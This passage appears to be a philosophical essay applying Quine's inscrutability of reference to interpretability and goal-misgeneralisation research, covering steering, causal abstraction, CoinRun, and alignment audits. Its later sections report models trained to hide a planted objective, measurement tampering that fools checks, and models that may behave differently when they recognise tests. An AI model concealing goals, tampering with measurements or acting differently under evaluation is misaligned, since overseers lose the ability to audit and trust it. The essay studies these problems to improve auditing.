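These answers show that the feature can influence what the model writes on almost any subject. They also provide some evidence against the view that the feature refers to the words "Golden Gate Bridge", because the model described the bridge's colour and cables as well as naming it. But in the pelican example the name came first, so it may have prompted the description. A better test would prevent the model from using the name and check whether it still mentions the orange paint and the cables.

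The answer about physical form may reflect a change in the model's beliefs. *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the model as thinking that it is the bridge. Alternatively, steering may only make the bridge a likely topic everywhere, so that a sentence beginning "I am" continues with the bridge. One could distinguish these explanations by asking the amplified model whether it can be moved to another city, or how many cars are on it now, and checking whether it reasons like something that believes it is a bridge.

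Amplifying a feature can also cause an effect that the feature does not represent. Chalmers discusses a sycophancy feature from the same study, which is active when the model flatters the user. A system can flatter people without having the concept of sycophancy, so this feature may be a disposition to flatter rather than a representation of flattery. If amplifying it produces flattery, either reading could be right.

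### A planned rabbit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes and found a feature labelled "rabbit" that was active before the model had written anything about a rabbit. In the example in Anthropic's summary, the opening line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

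Features for "rabbit" and "habit", which both rhyme with "grab it", were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they also injected a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", which fits the garden but does not rhyme. The same edits at other positions in the poem did not redirect the ending. This is good evidence that the model had chosen a final word in advance and used it to write the rest of the line, rather than writing word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end.

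It is less clear whether the feature concerns rabbits, the word "rabbit", or the rhyme. A project description on Manifund, a research funding website, reports that adding suitable vectors to a model's activations works well for making it rhyme with a chosen group of words, so models can have directions for rhymes. But the line still rhymed after the "rabbit" feature was suppressed, so that feature was probably not the only state responsible for the rhyme.

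It is harder to tell whether the feature refers to the animal or the word. "Bunny" names the same animal but would not have rhymed, so something in the model must have specified the word or its sound. Hunger and starvation suit an animal rather than a word, but a model that had planned only the word could still have written this line by using information about rabbits to lead up to it. It is also possible that the word in the finished poem inherits its referent from human language, as Rhee and others argue, while the feature used to plan it refers to the word itself.

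Further interventions could separate the two readings. The table gives what each predicts, assuming that the feature has an effect outside poems.

| Intervention | If the feature is about rabbits | If it is about the word "rabbit" |
|---|---|---|
| Add it before the last word of "The lettuce had been eaten by a" | "Rabbit" and "bunny" both become more likely | Mainly "rabbit" becomes more likely |
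| Add it at the same point in a French sentence | "Lapin" becomes more likely | "Lapin" changes little |
| Suppress it when a line is about to end in "Welsh rabbit", a dish of cheese on toast | The ending stays | The ending changes |
| Replace it in the poem with a feature that responds to descriptions of rabbits that avoid the word | The line can still end in "rabbit" | The line loses its planned ending |

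The French test seems practical, since Anthropic reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares many features between languages. The results could also be mixed. If adding the feature made the model slightly more likely to say "bunny" and much more likely to say "rabbit", the label might cover a combination of two directions, one for the animal and one for the word. The researchers would then have to change each direction separately.

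Another possible test is to inject the feature during an ordinary conversation and ask the model what it is thinking about. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes experiments in which models could sometimes notice and name an injected concept. A report of thinking about a small animal would suggest that the feature refers to the animal, while a report of thinking about a six-letter word would suggest that it refers to the word. But the model may make up a plausible report, and injecting the feature could make the word "rabbit" more likely in the answer without any introspection.

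None of these tests separates rabbits from undetached rabbit parts. French speakers use "lapin" whenever undetached rabbit parts are present, and cheese on toast contains neither rabbits nor their undetached parts.

### Causal abstraction and relabelling

Most of these experiments compare a network with a simpler program, such as the rules of Othello. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a theory of when such a program correctly describes a network, called causal abstraction. It requires a mapping τ from states of the network to values of the program's variables. The program is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every permitted intervention, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and then carrying it out in the program:

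τ(N(h)) = H(τ(h))

Here h is the state the researcher sets, and N(h) is what the network computes from it. H is the program's rule for the same step. In the Othello experiment, τ(h) is the edited board, H is the rule that determines the legal moves, and N(h) is the network's output, which τ translates into a set of moves. The edited network made a few errors, so the equation holds only approximately.

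Now take any one-to-one function π that exchanges the program's values for others. We can define a new mapping and a new rule:

τ′(h) = π(τ(h))

H′(v) = π(H(π⁻¹(v)))

The new rule changes a value back to the old one, applies the old rule and relabels the result. If the original program passes the test, so does the new one:

τ′(N(h)) = π(τ(N(h))) = π(H(τ(h))) = π(H(π⁻¹(τ′(h)))) = H′(τ′(h))

The proof holds for any h, so no intervention can make the new program fail where the old one succeeds. The function π can also leave some values unchanged, such as the moves the network outputs, so the two programs may predict the same visible behaviour.

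For example, suppose a network sees photographs of rabbits and answers how many carrots are needed to give each rabbit one. An internal state takes a different value for each number of rabbits. In the ordinary program, the value for n means "there are n rabbits", and the rule is one carrot per rabbit. In the relabelled program, the same value means "there are undetached rabbit parts that belong to n animals", and the rule is one carrot for each animal the parts belong to. If a researcher patches in the state for three rabbits when the photograph shows two, both programs predict that the network will answer "three". Quine's linguist also adjusted one interpretation to suit another when he changed the translation of "dos" to fit his translation of "gavagai", and a proxy function makes such adjustments for a whole language at once.

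Interventions remain informative despite relabelling. They can show that the network distinguishes four values rather than two, that one state affects another but not the reverse, and that changing the state for one square leaves the rest of the board unchanged. These findings describe the feature's causal role, which every relabelled program shares, so interventions alone cannot establish that the feature refers to rabbits.

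Intervention tests cannot even exclude relabellings that nobody would accept. Let π swap the labels "no rabbits" and "three rabbits", and change the program's rule so that the state labelled "no rabbits" produces three carrots and the state labelled "three rabbits" produces none. This program also passes every intervention test. It is a bad interpretation because the state it labels "no rabbits" occurs when the photograph shows three rabbits. To rule it out, we have to look at what activates the state.

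### When different explanations pass

Relabelling changes what we say the network's states mean but leaves the states unchanged. In practice, researchers also have to find the states, and the tests can support several incompatible answers.

Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. They trained the networks on simple logical functions, such as one that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several circuits in one network could each reproduce its behaviour, and a single circuit often had several interpretations. Different programs also passed the test for causal abstraction, and one program could match different parts of the same network. We can't infer from such small networks how often this happens in a large model, but they show that more than one explanation can pass the test even when researchers can check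 every candidate.

A patch can also produce the expected output for the wrong reason, a problem Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described in 2023. To illustrate it, suppose a network has three units, h₁, h₂ and h₃, and its output is h₁ + 2h₃. A photograph of a rabbit produces the activations (1, 1, 0) and an output of 1, while a photograph of a dog produces (−1, −1, 0) and an output of −1. The second unit doesn't affect the output, and the third is 0 for all ordinary photographs.

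A researcher tests the direction (0, 1, 1)/√2 by patching its strength from the dog into the rabbit. The activations become (1, 0, −1), and the output is 1 − 2 = −1, the same as for a dog. She may wrongly conclude that this direction carries the distinction between rabbits and dogs, when it is carried by the first unit, which the patch left unchanged. The patch works because her direction combines the second unit, which correlates with the animal but has no effect on the output, with the third, which affects the output but is normally zero. Ablating the direction for ordinary photographs would not expose the mistake, because removing it from (1, 1, 0) gives (1, 0.5, −0.5) and an output of 0, which also seems to confirm her conclusion. To find the mistake, she would have to test the second and third units separately and notice that the third is zero unless she intervenes.

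The mapping τ can be another source of error. Researchers usually restrict it to linear functions, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Denis Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly general assumptions, a sufficiently flexible mapping can match any network to any program. They also demonstrated this on language models with random weights, using sentences to complete such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The untrained models couldn't do the task, but the mapping passed 100 per cent of the intervention tests. The mapping evidently performed the computation that researchers would have attributed to the network.

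This result is a reason to check how powerful a mapping is. The first Othello study used nonlinear probes, but they were not so flexible that they could recover a board from any network. When Li and colleagues trained such probes on a network with random weights, the probes misclassified about 26 per cent of squares, compared with as few as 1.7 per cent for the trained network.

Another problem is that features can look separate but have overlapping effects. For *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated about 383,000 sentences with controlled grammatical voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained sparse autoencoders on two language models' activations for these sentences. Each of the four concepts was spread over many latents, but most latents responded to at most one concept, so by this measure they looked well separated.

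The team then amplified the latent that most affected each value of a concept and measured what else changed. They scored selectivity by dividing the change in the intended concept by the sum of the changes in the others. For a standard sparse autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, the average score was 0.25 when the concepts were almost uncorrelated in the training sentences. A latent with that score changes the other concepts, taken together, four times as much as the intended one. Some latents did much better, and the best scored 1.16.

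When the team amplified two latents at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects. The latents barely interacted, so the interference did not come from their occupying the same part of activation space. They still affected unrelated concepts later in the network. A researcher who amplifies the rabbit feature and gets cheerful stories about rabbits should therefore not conclude that the feature also represents cheerfulness, since the change in mood may be a side effect.

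### Saying what an intervention is meant to identify

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that many disputes in interpretability arise because researchers don't state which quantity they want to estimate. They ask researchers to specify three things. The estimand is the quantity that would answer the question, such as the change in how often a model refuses requests when a feature is set to zero. The intervention class is the set of changes the claim covers. The equivalence class is the set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot distinguish.

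A quantity is identifiable if all hypotheses in an equivalence class give it the same value and hypotheses in different classes give it different values. Measuring it tells us which class is correct, but not which hypothesis within that class. To narrow the answer further, researchers need new kinds of evidence or more assumptions, and Joshi and colleagues want them to state those assumptions. For example, if suppressing a feature stops the model from refusing certain requests, the experiment supports a claim about those requests and that edit. It does not show that the feature is the model's only refusal mechanism, or that the edit will work on untested requests.

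They compare an interpreter to someone with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at the filings, weighing them and picking them up reveals no difference, but a magnet does. They cite Quine for the view that behaviour allows several interpretations, and conclude that what we can identify depends on the interactions available to us. The comparison fits rabbits and decoys well, because a caption or a flaw in the wood can distinguish them. It is doubtful that any similar test could distinguish rabbits from undetached rabbit parts.

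Joshi and colleagues also hold that determining a feature's meaning requires counterfactual evidence, which shows what the model would have done with the same input if something inside it had been different. This is a stricter requirement than showing an average effect over many inputs, and it could help with the planned rabbit, where the question is what this particular line would have been. Counterfactual evidence would not distinguish rabbits from undetached rabbit parts, because both hypotheses predict the same counterfactual results and so belong to the same equivalence class.

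### Combining interventions with controlled inputs

Varying the inputs and changing the feature inside the network exclude different mistakes. Suppose the rabbit direction stays active when a rabbit goes behind a bush but is inactive for a decoy with visible wood grain. Suppose also that when a researcher adds the direction while the network processes a picture of an empty lawn, the network predicts that something will eat the clover. The inputs count against "rabbit-appearance", and the intervention shows that the direction affects what the network predicts. Together, they also exclude the relabelling that exchanges "no rabbits" and "three rabbits", since that label would be false of the photographs. The remaining relabellings are those whose old and new labels are true of exactly the same scenes, including undetached rabbit parts and the substitutes supplied by proxy functions.

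But Mueller and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the latents that best detect a concept in the input are often not the ones that control it in the output. A researcher who picks a latent because it responds to rabbits may therefore find that changing it has little effect, while changing a latent with a less convincing response makes the model write about rabbits.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui gave rhyming couplets to Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models at more than ten sizes. In all three families, a linear probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme, and it did so more accurately in larger models. But patching the activations showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information.

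The other models may choose the rhyme later, when they reach the end of the line. The probe could still succeed at the line break, because the sound of the first line's last word is enough to predict the rhyme. On a purely correlational theory of content, the activations at the line break represent the coming rhyme in all of these models. If representation instead requires that the model use those activations to produce the rhyme, then only Gemma-3-27B represents it there, as far as the patching shows. A researcher with only the probe's results would have labeled the activations the same way in every model.

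## Experiments on what a system's goal is about

A system can have a feature that detects rabbits without doing anything about them. When a system does act to obtain something, we can also ask what its goal is about. Suppose engineers reward a robot for finding rabbits, and every rabbit in the training field sits beside a burrow. The robot might learn to look for rabbits or for burrows, since both earn the same reward. Several research groups have deliberately created this kind of situation, then separated the intended object from its stand-in to see which one the system pursued.

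### The coin and the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that its actions earn more reward. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the team moved it to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

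How often an agent gets the coin is a poor measure of whether the coin is its goal, because an agent that ignores coins will often run into one by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and its agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

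Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much more reliably if just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level was enough to produce this effect.

An agent that heads for the end of the level might be aiming for the wall there or simply moving right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through it every time, which favours "move right". But the network has a second output, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to it. So the agent's movements fit "move right", the critic's estimates fit "reach the wall", and neither fits "get the coin". It isn't obvious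 whether we should count moving right or reaching the wall as the system's goal.

Another of their games closely resembled the decoy test. The agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the team reversed the proportions, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The game also displayed collected keys in a corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach these pictures. Its goal may have been about anything that looks like a key, or it may have mistaken the pictures for keys it could collect.

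Sometimes the designers have not settled what the intended object is. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent in a maze game for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, which shows that colour mattered more to its choice than shape. But neither object is a yellow line, so the training does not determine which one is correct. The researchers acknowledge that the choice is a mistake only if the designers meant the agent to collect lines and not gems.

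### A wrong goal or a wrong belief

We could also describe the CoinRun agent as pursuing the coin and expecting to find it at the right-hand end. This description changes both the goal and the belief but predicts the same behaviour, much as Quine's linguist offsets a new translation of "gavagai" with a new translation of "same".

The critic's estimate is some evidence against this description, because a coin in plain view should have raised it if the network's goal was to find coins. But the network may not recognise a coin that is away from its usual wall, a possibility that Langosco and colleagues mention. Researchers could test this by looking in the network for a feature that responds to the coin wherever it is.

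Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh distinguished two reasons why behaviour may fail to reveal a goal. Goals are experimentally unidentifiable if they lead to the same behaviour in every situation observed so far but would lead to different behaviour in some other situation. They are representationally unidentifiable if they lead to the same behaviour in every possible situation, for example because one reward function is twice the other. The first is a case of underdetermination, which moving the coin resolved. The second is closer to inscrutability. "Reach a coin" and "reach an undetached part of a coin" are more alike still, since they describe the same reward function: the game awards points at exactly the same moments under both descriptions.

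Langosco and colleagues use Bayes' theorem to infer a goal from behaviour:

η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) η(R)

Here τ is the sequence of situations and actions, and R is a candidate reward function. η(R) is the probability we gave R beforehand, and p(τ | R) is the probability of τ if the agent pursues R. In the training levels, the agent would run to the far end whether it pursued the coin or the right-hand end, so watching it do so doesn't change the relative probability of the two goals. Now suppose the coin is halfway along. An agent that pursues coins might miss it one time in twenty, and one that pursues the right-hand end nine times in ten. A single miss then multiplies the odds in favour of the right-hand end by 0.9/0.05, or 18.

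### The cheese inside the maze network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside one of these agents. Langosco's team had trained it to find cheese that was always within the top-right 5 by 5 squares of a maze. Mini and colleagues placed the cheese elsewhere and studied about 5,000 mazes in which the route to the cheese split from the route to the corner. The network reached the cheese in about 71 per cent of them. Using three distances, including the one from the cheese to the corner, they predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. They conclude that it has at least two goals and that the circumstances determine which one it pursues.

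About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a grid of 16 by 16 activations. In 11 of these channels, the activity followed the cheese as the researchers moved it around the maze. They replaced the activations in these 11 channels with activations from a different maze and checked whether the network's most probable move changed at the point where the routes split. It changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the location of the cheese, though they seem to carry some other information too, since the move sometimes changed even when the cheese was in the same place.

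Changing a single activation out of 32,768 was often enough to send the network to a chosen part of the maze, past the real cheese. This did not work for every location, and moving the cheese itself was more effective, so the network probably has other mechanisms for finding cheese.

These results make it less plausible that the network goes to the corner only because it fails to notice cheese elsewhere. Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representations of a goal, but the channels may only register where the cheese is, while later layers determine whether the network goes there. Another of their experiments fits the second interpretation. They recorded how the activations differed with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted this difference while the network ran. The network sought cheese less, often as if it no longer detected cheese at that location. If the difference represented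 how strongly the network pursues cheese, we might expect adding it to make the network seek cheese more, but it did not.

The experiments also don't separate cheese from its appearance. In this game, cheese is a picture plus a rule that reaching it ends the episode and earns 10 points. A decoy would be the same picture without the rule, so the network could not distinguish it from cheese before reaching it.

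### From game-playing networks to language models

CoinRun and the maze agent are several years old, and each network learned only one kind of game, but researchers still use the same design. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) trained agents on similar cheese mazes and scored them separately on levels where the intended goal and a proxy goal require different actions. When agents scored poorly on the intended goal in these levels, they tended to score well on the proxy, although the proxy had played no part in training. Scoring both goals helps to distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from one that failed to navigate the maze.

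In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to walk to a goal square on a text grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. The team then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. In a third version, two equally short routes led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key 67.3 per cent of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grids without a key.

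This experiment differs from CoinRun because nobody trained the model on grids where keys and goals coincided. The model may have learned from ordinary text that keys are usually worth having. It may also have treated the key as a precaution, since the prompt explained what keys and doors do. In that case, its goal was always the goal square, and it was wrong about whether the key might help.

The team also trained probes on the model's activations. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's actions broadly agreed with this map. A map like this can help distinguish a wrong goal from a wrong belief, provided the model uses what the probes detect. For example, if the model moves away from the goal square but towards where its internal map puts the goal, the mistake is probably in the map.

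### Diamonds and measurements of diamonds

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents a version of the question about rabbits and rabbit-appearance in which the experimenters know the answer. It introduces four datasets in which the measurements meant to show whether an event happened can be wrong.

The simplest set consists of short computer programs. Each program places a diamond in a vault, and then a "protector" and a "robber" run code that may change the contents. Three measurements then check the vault's shine, its hardness, and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond". When all three are positive, the case is a real positive if the diamond is there and a fake positive if it is gone. In a fake positive, for example, the robber may have left behind a rock as hard as a diamond, while other code makes the vault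 report the right shine and description.

A language model first learns to predict the measurements. The researchers then try to turn it into a detector that separates real positives from fake ones, without training on labels for which positives are real. Some examples are trusted, so their measurements always match the truth. In these, "the diamond is there" and "all measurements are positive" are always true together, like the coin and the end of the level. The other examples are untrusted, and some of them contain tampering.

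The score, called AUROC, is the probability that the detector rates a random real positive above a random fake one. If the detector gives three real positives 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two fake ones 0.8 and 0.3, the real positive has the higher rating in four of the six pairs, so the score is 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector scores 1. The researchers trained another model on the true labels to show roughly how well a detector could do.

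One of their techniques trains a probe to recognise examples whose measurements disagree with one another, since disagreement suggests tampering. Another finds the direction that separates examples with all measurements positive from the rest, and ablates it. A probe trained on the trusted examples then has to rely on something else, which the researchers hope will be the diamond itself.

| Examples | Event | Measurements | Result |
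|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The diamond is still there | Shine, hardness and printed description | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | A company has made its profit target | What an auditor would find from the bank's website, a phone call and the transactions | Three techniques beat the baselines but stayed far from perfect |
| Text properties | A text meets a certain condition | Signs of the edits that the condition triggers | Two techniques beat the baselines but stayed well below the model trained on true labels |
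| Function correctness | A program is correct | It passes its test cases | No technique clearly beat the baselines |

The paper is inconsistent about the diamonds. It states in one place that none of the four techniques comes close to the model trained on true labels, and in another that all four do. On the stories, some probes trained on trusted examples scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rate the fake positives higher than the real ones.

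A detector can also succeed without a feature for diamonds. The probe trained on disagreeing measurements may detect signs of tampering and treat everything else as genuine. Such a probe would be useful in practice, but it could be wrong about a diamond that disappeared without any suspicious code.

Another difficulty is that the "true" answer for each story comes from GPT-4, which reads the story and judges whether the account would really contain the money. A detector with a perfect score might therefore track GPT-4's opinion. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that a system trained on an evaluator's feedback may learn to simulate the evaluator instead of learning to be honest, even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. The theorem does not show that this will happen in any particular case.

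### Models with a planted objective

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden objective and others try to discover it. Samuel Marks and colleagues created the best-known example in 2025. As *Diff Mining* (2026) describes, they gave a language model 52 false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. These included the beliefs that reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is completely inappropriate, and that they penalise a certain way of writing Kotlin code. The hidden objective was to do what reward models supposedly prefer, and further training taught the model to conceal it.

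Anthropic first gave the game to teams of human researchers. Each person can play only once, because they then know the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents that can play repeatedly from the same starting point. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts. It often got stuck on an early hypothesis. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. These figures may be too high, because Anthropic also used this game while developing the agents.

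Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. In one example, the tools led an agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and a further check confirmed it. This reveals one of the model's habits, but the agent still has to work out what connects that habit to the others.

*Diff Mining* later tried a different method on the same model. The method compares the scores a model gives to possible next words before and after training, and picks out the words whose scores changed most. These included "Kotlin" and "chocolate", which point an auditor to the right subjects. But "chocolate" alone doesn't show whether the model favours or avoids chocolate, or that the habit has anything to do with reward models.

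Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, extended the approach to 56 models. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They planted each one in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing it, and used two methods to discourage confessions. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses about its planted behaviour per attempt. Another language model judged whether any of the ten was right.

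| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a second model that writes openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any kind of model. The investigator's tool listed latents active on 50 general questions, which might not activate the latents relevant to a planted behaviour that appears only in special circumstances. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the investigator sometimes failed to use good evidence that a tool provided. The low success rate may therefore reflect the investigator's limitations as well as the tool's.

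Sparse autoencoders did much better in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026). This study planted three objectives in each of two models. One objective was to promote a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse. The study compared each model with a set of reference models and trained a sparse autoencoder on whatever the reference models could not account for. It then ranked the latents by how much more active they were on texts that showed the objective than on control texts. The latent for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs.

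To make this ranking, however, the researchers had to start with texts in which the model was promoting the dessert. The result shows that a sparse autoencoder can isolate a planted objective once someone knows which texts express it. An auditor in the Marks game doesn't know this, and neither did the investigator in AuditBench.

### How the experimenters describe what they planted

Planting an answer lets researchers measure how often an audit succeeds and identify tools that mislead. Without the planted answers, they could not have known that steering towards honesty made the investigator perform worse. But Anthropic warns that planted behaviours may not resemble those that arise on their own in real models.

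The experimenters know how they trained a model and can check what it does, but they describe its objective in their own words. A model that adds chocolate to a recipe might be trying to please reward models, or it might just have a habit of adding chocolate. A test could distinguish these by convincing the model that reward models now dislike chocolate. The model should then stop adding it if it was trying to please them, whereas a habit should persist.

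AuditBench has a similar ambiguity. Its models play a fictitious AI system called PRISM-4, and some of them learned their behaviour from documents about how PRISM-4 acts. Such a model may have acquired an objective of its own, or it may be accurately playing a character who has one. The judge compares the investigator's guesses with the experimenters' description of the behaviour, so the guess "this model flatters users" could count as correct in either case. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher could give the model a different name and see whether it still flatters people.

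## What indeterminate reference means for an audit of an AI's values

An auditor wants to know which outcomes an AI system would bring about if it could. Suppose she finds that a system's goal involves its rabbit feature. If Quine is right that no fact settles what the feature refers to, it seems that no fact settles what the system values either, so she couldn't say what its values are. The same would be true if the goal involved a feature for people. How much this matters depends on which rival readings remain, because only some of them affect what the system would do.

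### Three worlds with rabbits

Suppose the system can bring about one of three worlds. World A has ten 1 kg rabbits, world B has six 2 kg rabbits, and world C has one 1 kg rabbit and a thousand photographs of rabbits. The table shows how each world scores on four readings of the system's goal, counting each rabbit and each photograph as one rabbit-appearance.

| What the system values | A | B | C | Ranking, best first |
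|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rabbits | 10 | 6 | 1 | A, B, C |
| Kilograms of rabbit | 10 | 12 | 1 | B, A, C |
| Number of rabbit-appearances | 10 | 6 | 1,001 | C, A, B |
| Number of things that are the universe minus a rabbit | 10 | 6 | 1 | A, B, C |

The readings "number of rabbits", "kilograms of rabbit" and "number of rabbit-appearances" can be told apart because each leads the system to choose a different world. The difference matters in practice, since a system that chose world C would badly serve anyone who wanted a world full of rabbits.

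The last row uses the proxy function that maps each rabbit to its complement, the rest of the universe. Each rabbit has its own complement, so this reading gives every possible world the same score as "number of rabbits" does, and every gamble the same expected score. On both readings, an even chance of A or C is worth 5.5 and B is worth 6, so the system prefers B. On the rabbit-appearance reading, the same gamble is worth 505.5, and the system prefers it to B.

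The scores match only if the interpreter adjusts all the other words too. Suppose the system values kilograms of rabbit and each world weighs 1,000 kg in total. If the interpreter replaces rabbits with their complements but keeps the usual meaning of "weighs", A scores 10 × 999 = 9,990, B scores 6 × 998 = 5,988 and C scores 999. The ranking changes from B, A, C to A, B, C. If the interpreter also takes "weighs 2 kg" to apply to the complement of anything that weighs 2 kg, the scores return to 10, 12 and 1.

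The same reasoning applies to undetached rabbit parts. A system that wants as much undetached rabbit part as possible will prefer B, so a choice between A and B distinguishes it from a system that values the number of rabbits. A system that values the number of animals to which undetached rabbit parts belong will prefer A. No choice could distinguish that system from the one that values the number of rabbits, but the auditor does not need to tell them apart, because they would do the same things.

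Inscrutability of reference does not by itself defeat an audit, because compensated readings leave the ranking of outcomes unchanged. On Quine's view, an auditor who reports that a system values "rabbits" can't be wrong on the ground that it really values their complements, because there is no fact about which of the two it values. Someone who thinks there is such a fact, perhaps because reference is a causal relation, can use that relation to rule out the complements.

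### Situations nobody has tested

The argument so far depends on the auditor knowing how the system ranks every outcome, but she can test only some of them. Suppose she offers it only worlds with no photographs, in which every rabbit weighs 1 kg. The number of rabbits, the kilograms of rabbit and the number of rabbit-appearances are then equal in every world, so the system's choices cannot show which of the three it values. This is ordinary underdetermination, but it could still cause harm if the system later gets the chance to print photographs.

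Random testing may not help much. If one situation in a thousand separates two readings, the chance that 1,000 random tests include none of these situations is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Constructing such situations deliberately is better, but the auditor can do this only for readings she has thought of.

The system may also recognise that it is being tested. If so, no test that it recognises can rule out a reading such as "rabbits during tests, photographs otherwise". In its February 2026 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes the possibility that the model recognises tests as the biggest challenge for its alignment assessments, which examine whether a model's behaviour and goals match what its developers intend. As one countermeasure, Anthropic suppressed features that might lead the model to believe it was in a test, and ran most of its important evaluations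 both with and without this suppression.

The effect of suppressing features that seem to represent tests depends on what those features refer to. If one of them refers to artificial-looking text instead, suppressing it would make an implausible test seem more natural, but the model could still recognise a realistic test by other signs. Researchers could distinguish these two readings by recording the feature's activation on genuine requests that look contrived and on tests that closely copy real work.

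### When the system's picture of the world changes

Two readings can also agree on every situation the system can currently conceive of, then diverge when it learns more. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls the underlying problem an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is its model of the world, including the objects and states it takes to exist. If programmers define a goal in terms of one ontology and the agent replaces that ontology, the goal may no longer have a clear meaning. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it may not know which states satisfy its goal.

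De Blanc also gives a simpler example. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four places, where it can move left or right. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places.

In the four-place corridor, the right end was three steps from the left end. "Stand at the right end" and "stand three steps from the left end" therefore ranked every state the same way, and no test within the four-place corridor could tell them apart. In the five-place corridor, the first goal picks out the fifth place and the second picks out the fourth. De Blanc finds the fifth place much more natural, but allows that one could just about defend the fourth because the corridor is longer than expected.

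De Blanc proposes translating the old goal with a function φ, which maps each state in the new model to a probability distribution over states in the old one. The value of a new state s is the expected value of the old utility function U over φ(s). He chooses φ, together with a function in the opposite direction, so that each model can simulate the other as accurately as possible, predicting both the effects of the agent's moves and what the agent will see.

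The best mapping φ from ten runs of a search program matched the two ends of the new corridor with the two ends of the old one. It matched the new second place with the old second place, the new fourth with the old third, and the new middle place with either the old second or the old third, each with a probability of about one half. The right end of the new corridor therefore has a utility of 1 and every other place has 0, as we would expect. Other goals translate less neatly. If the agent had wanted to stand in the old second place, the same φ would give the new second place a utility of 1 and the middle place about 0.5.

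This procedure uses only the structure of the two models, not the labels on their states, so it gives the same answer whether we describe the old goal as "the right end" or "three steps from the left end". It would also treat rabbits and their complements alike. But a real system may not follow this procedure. The auditor cannot predict from the system's current ranking how it will extend its goal, so she has to test this separately. She could teach the system about detailed computer simulations of rabbits, then see whether it counts them as rabbits.

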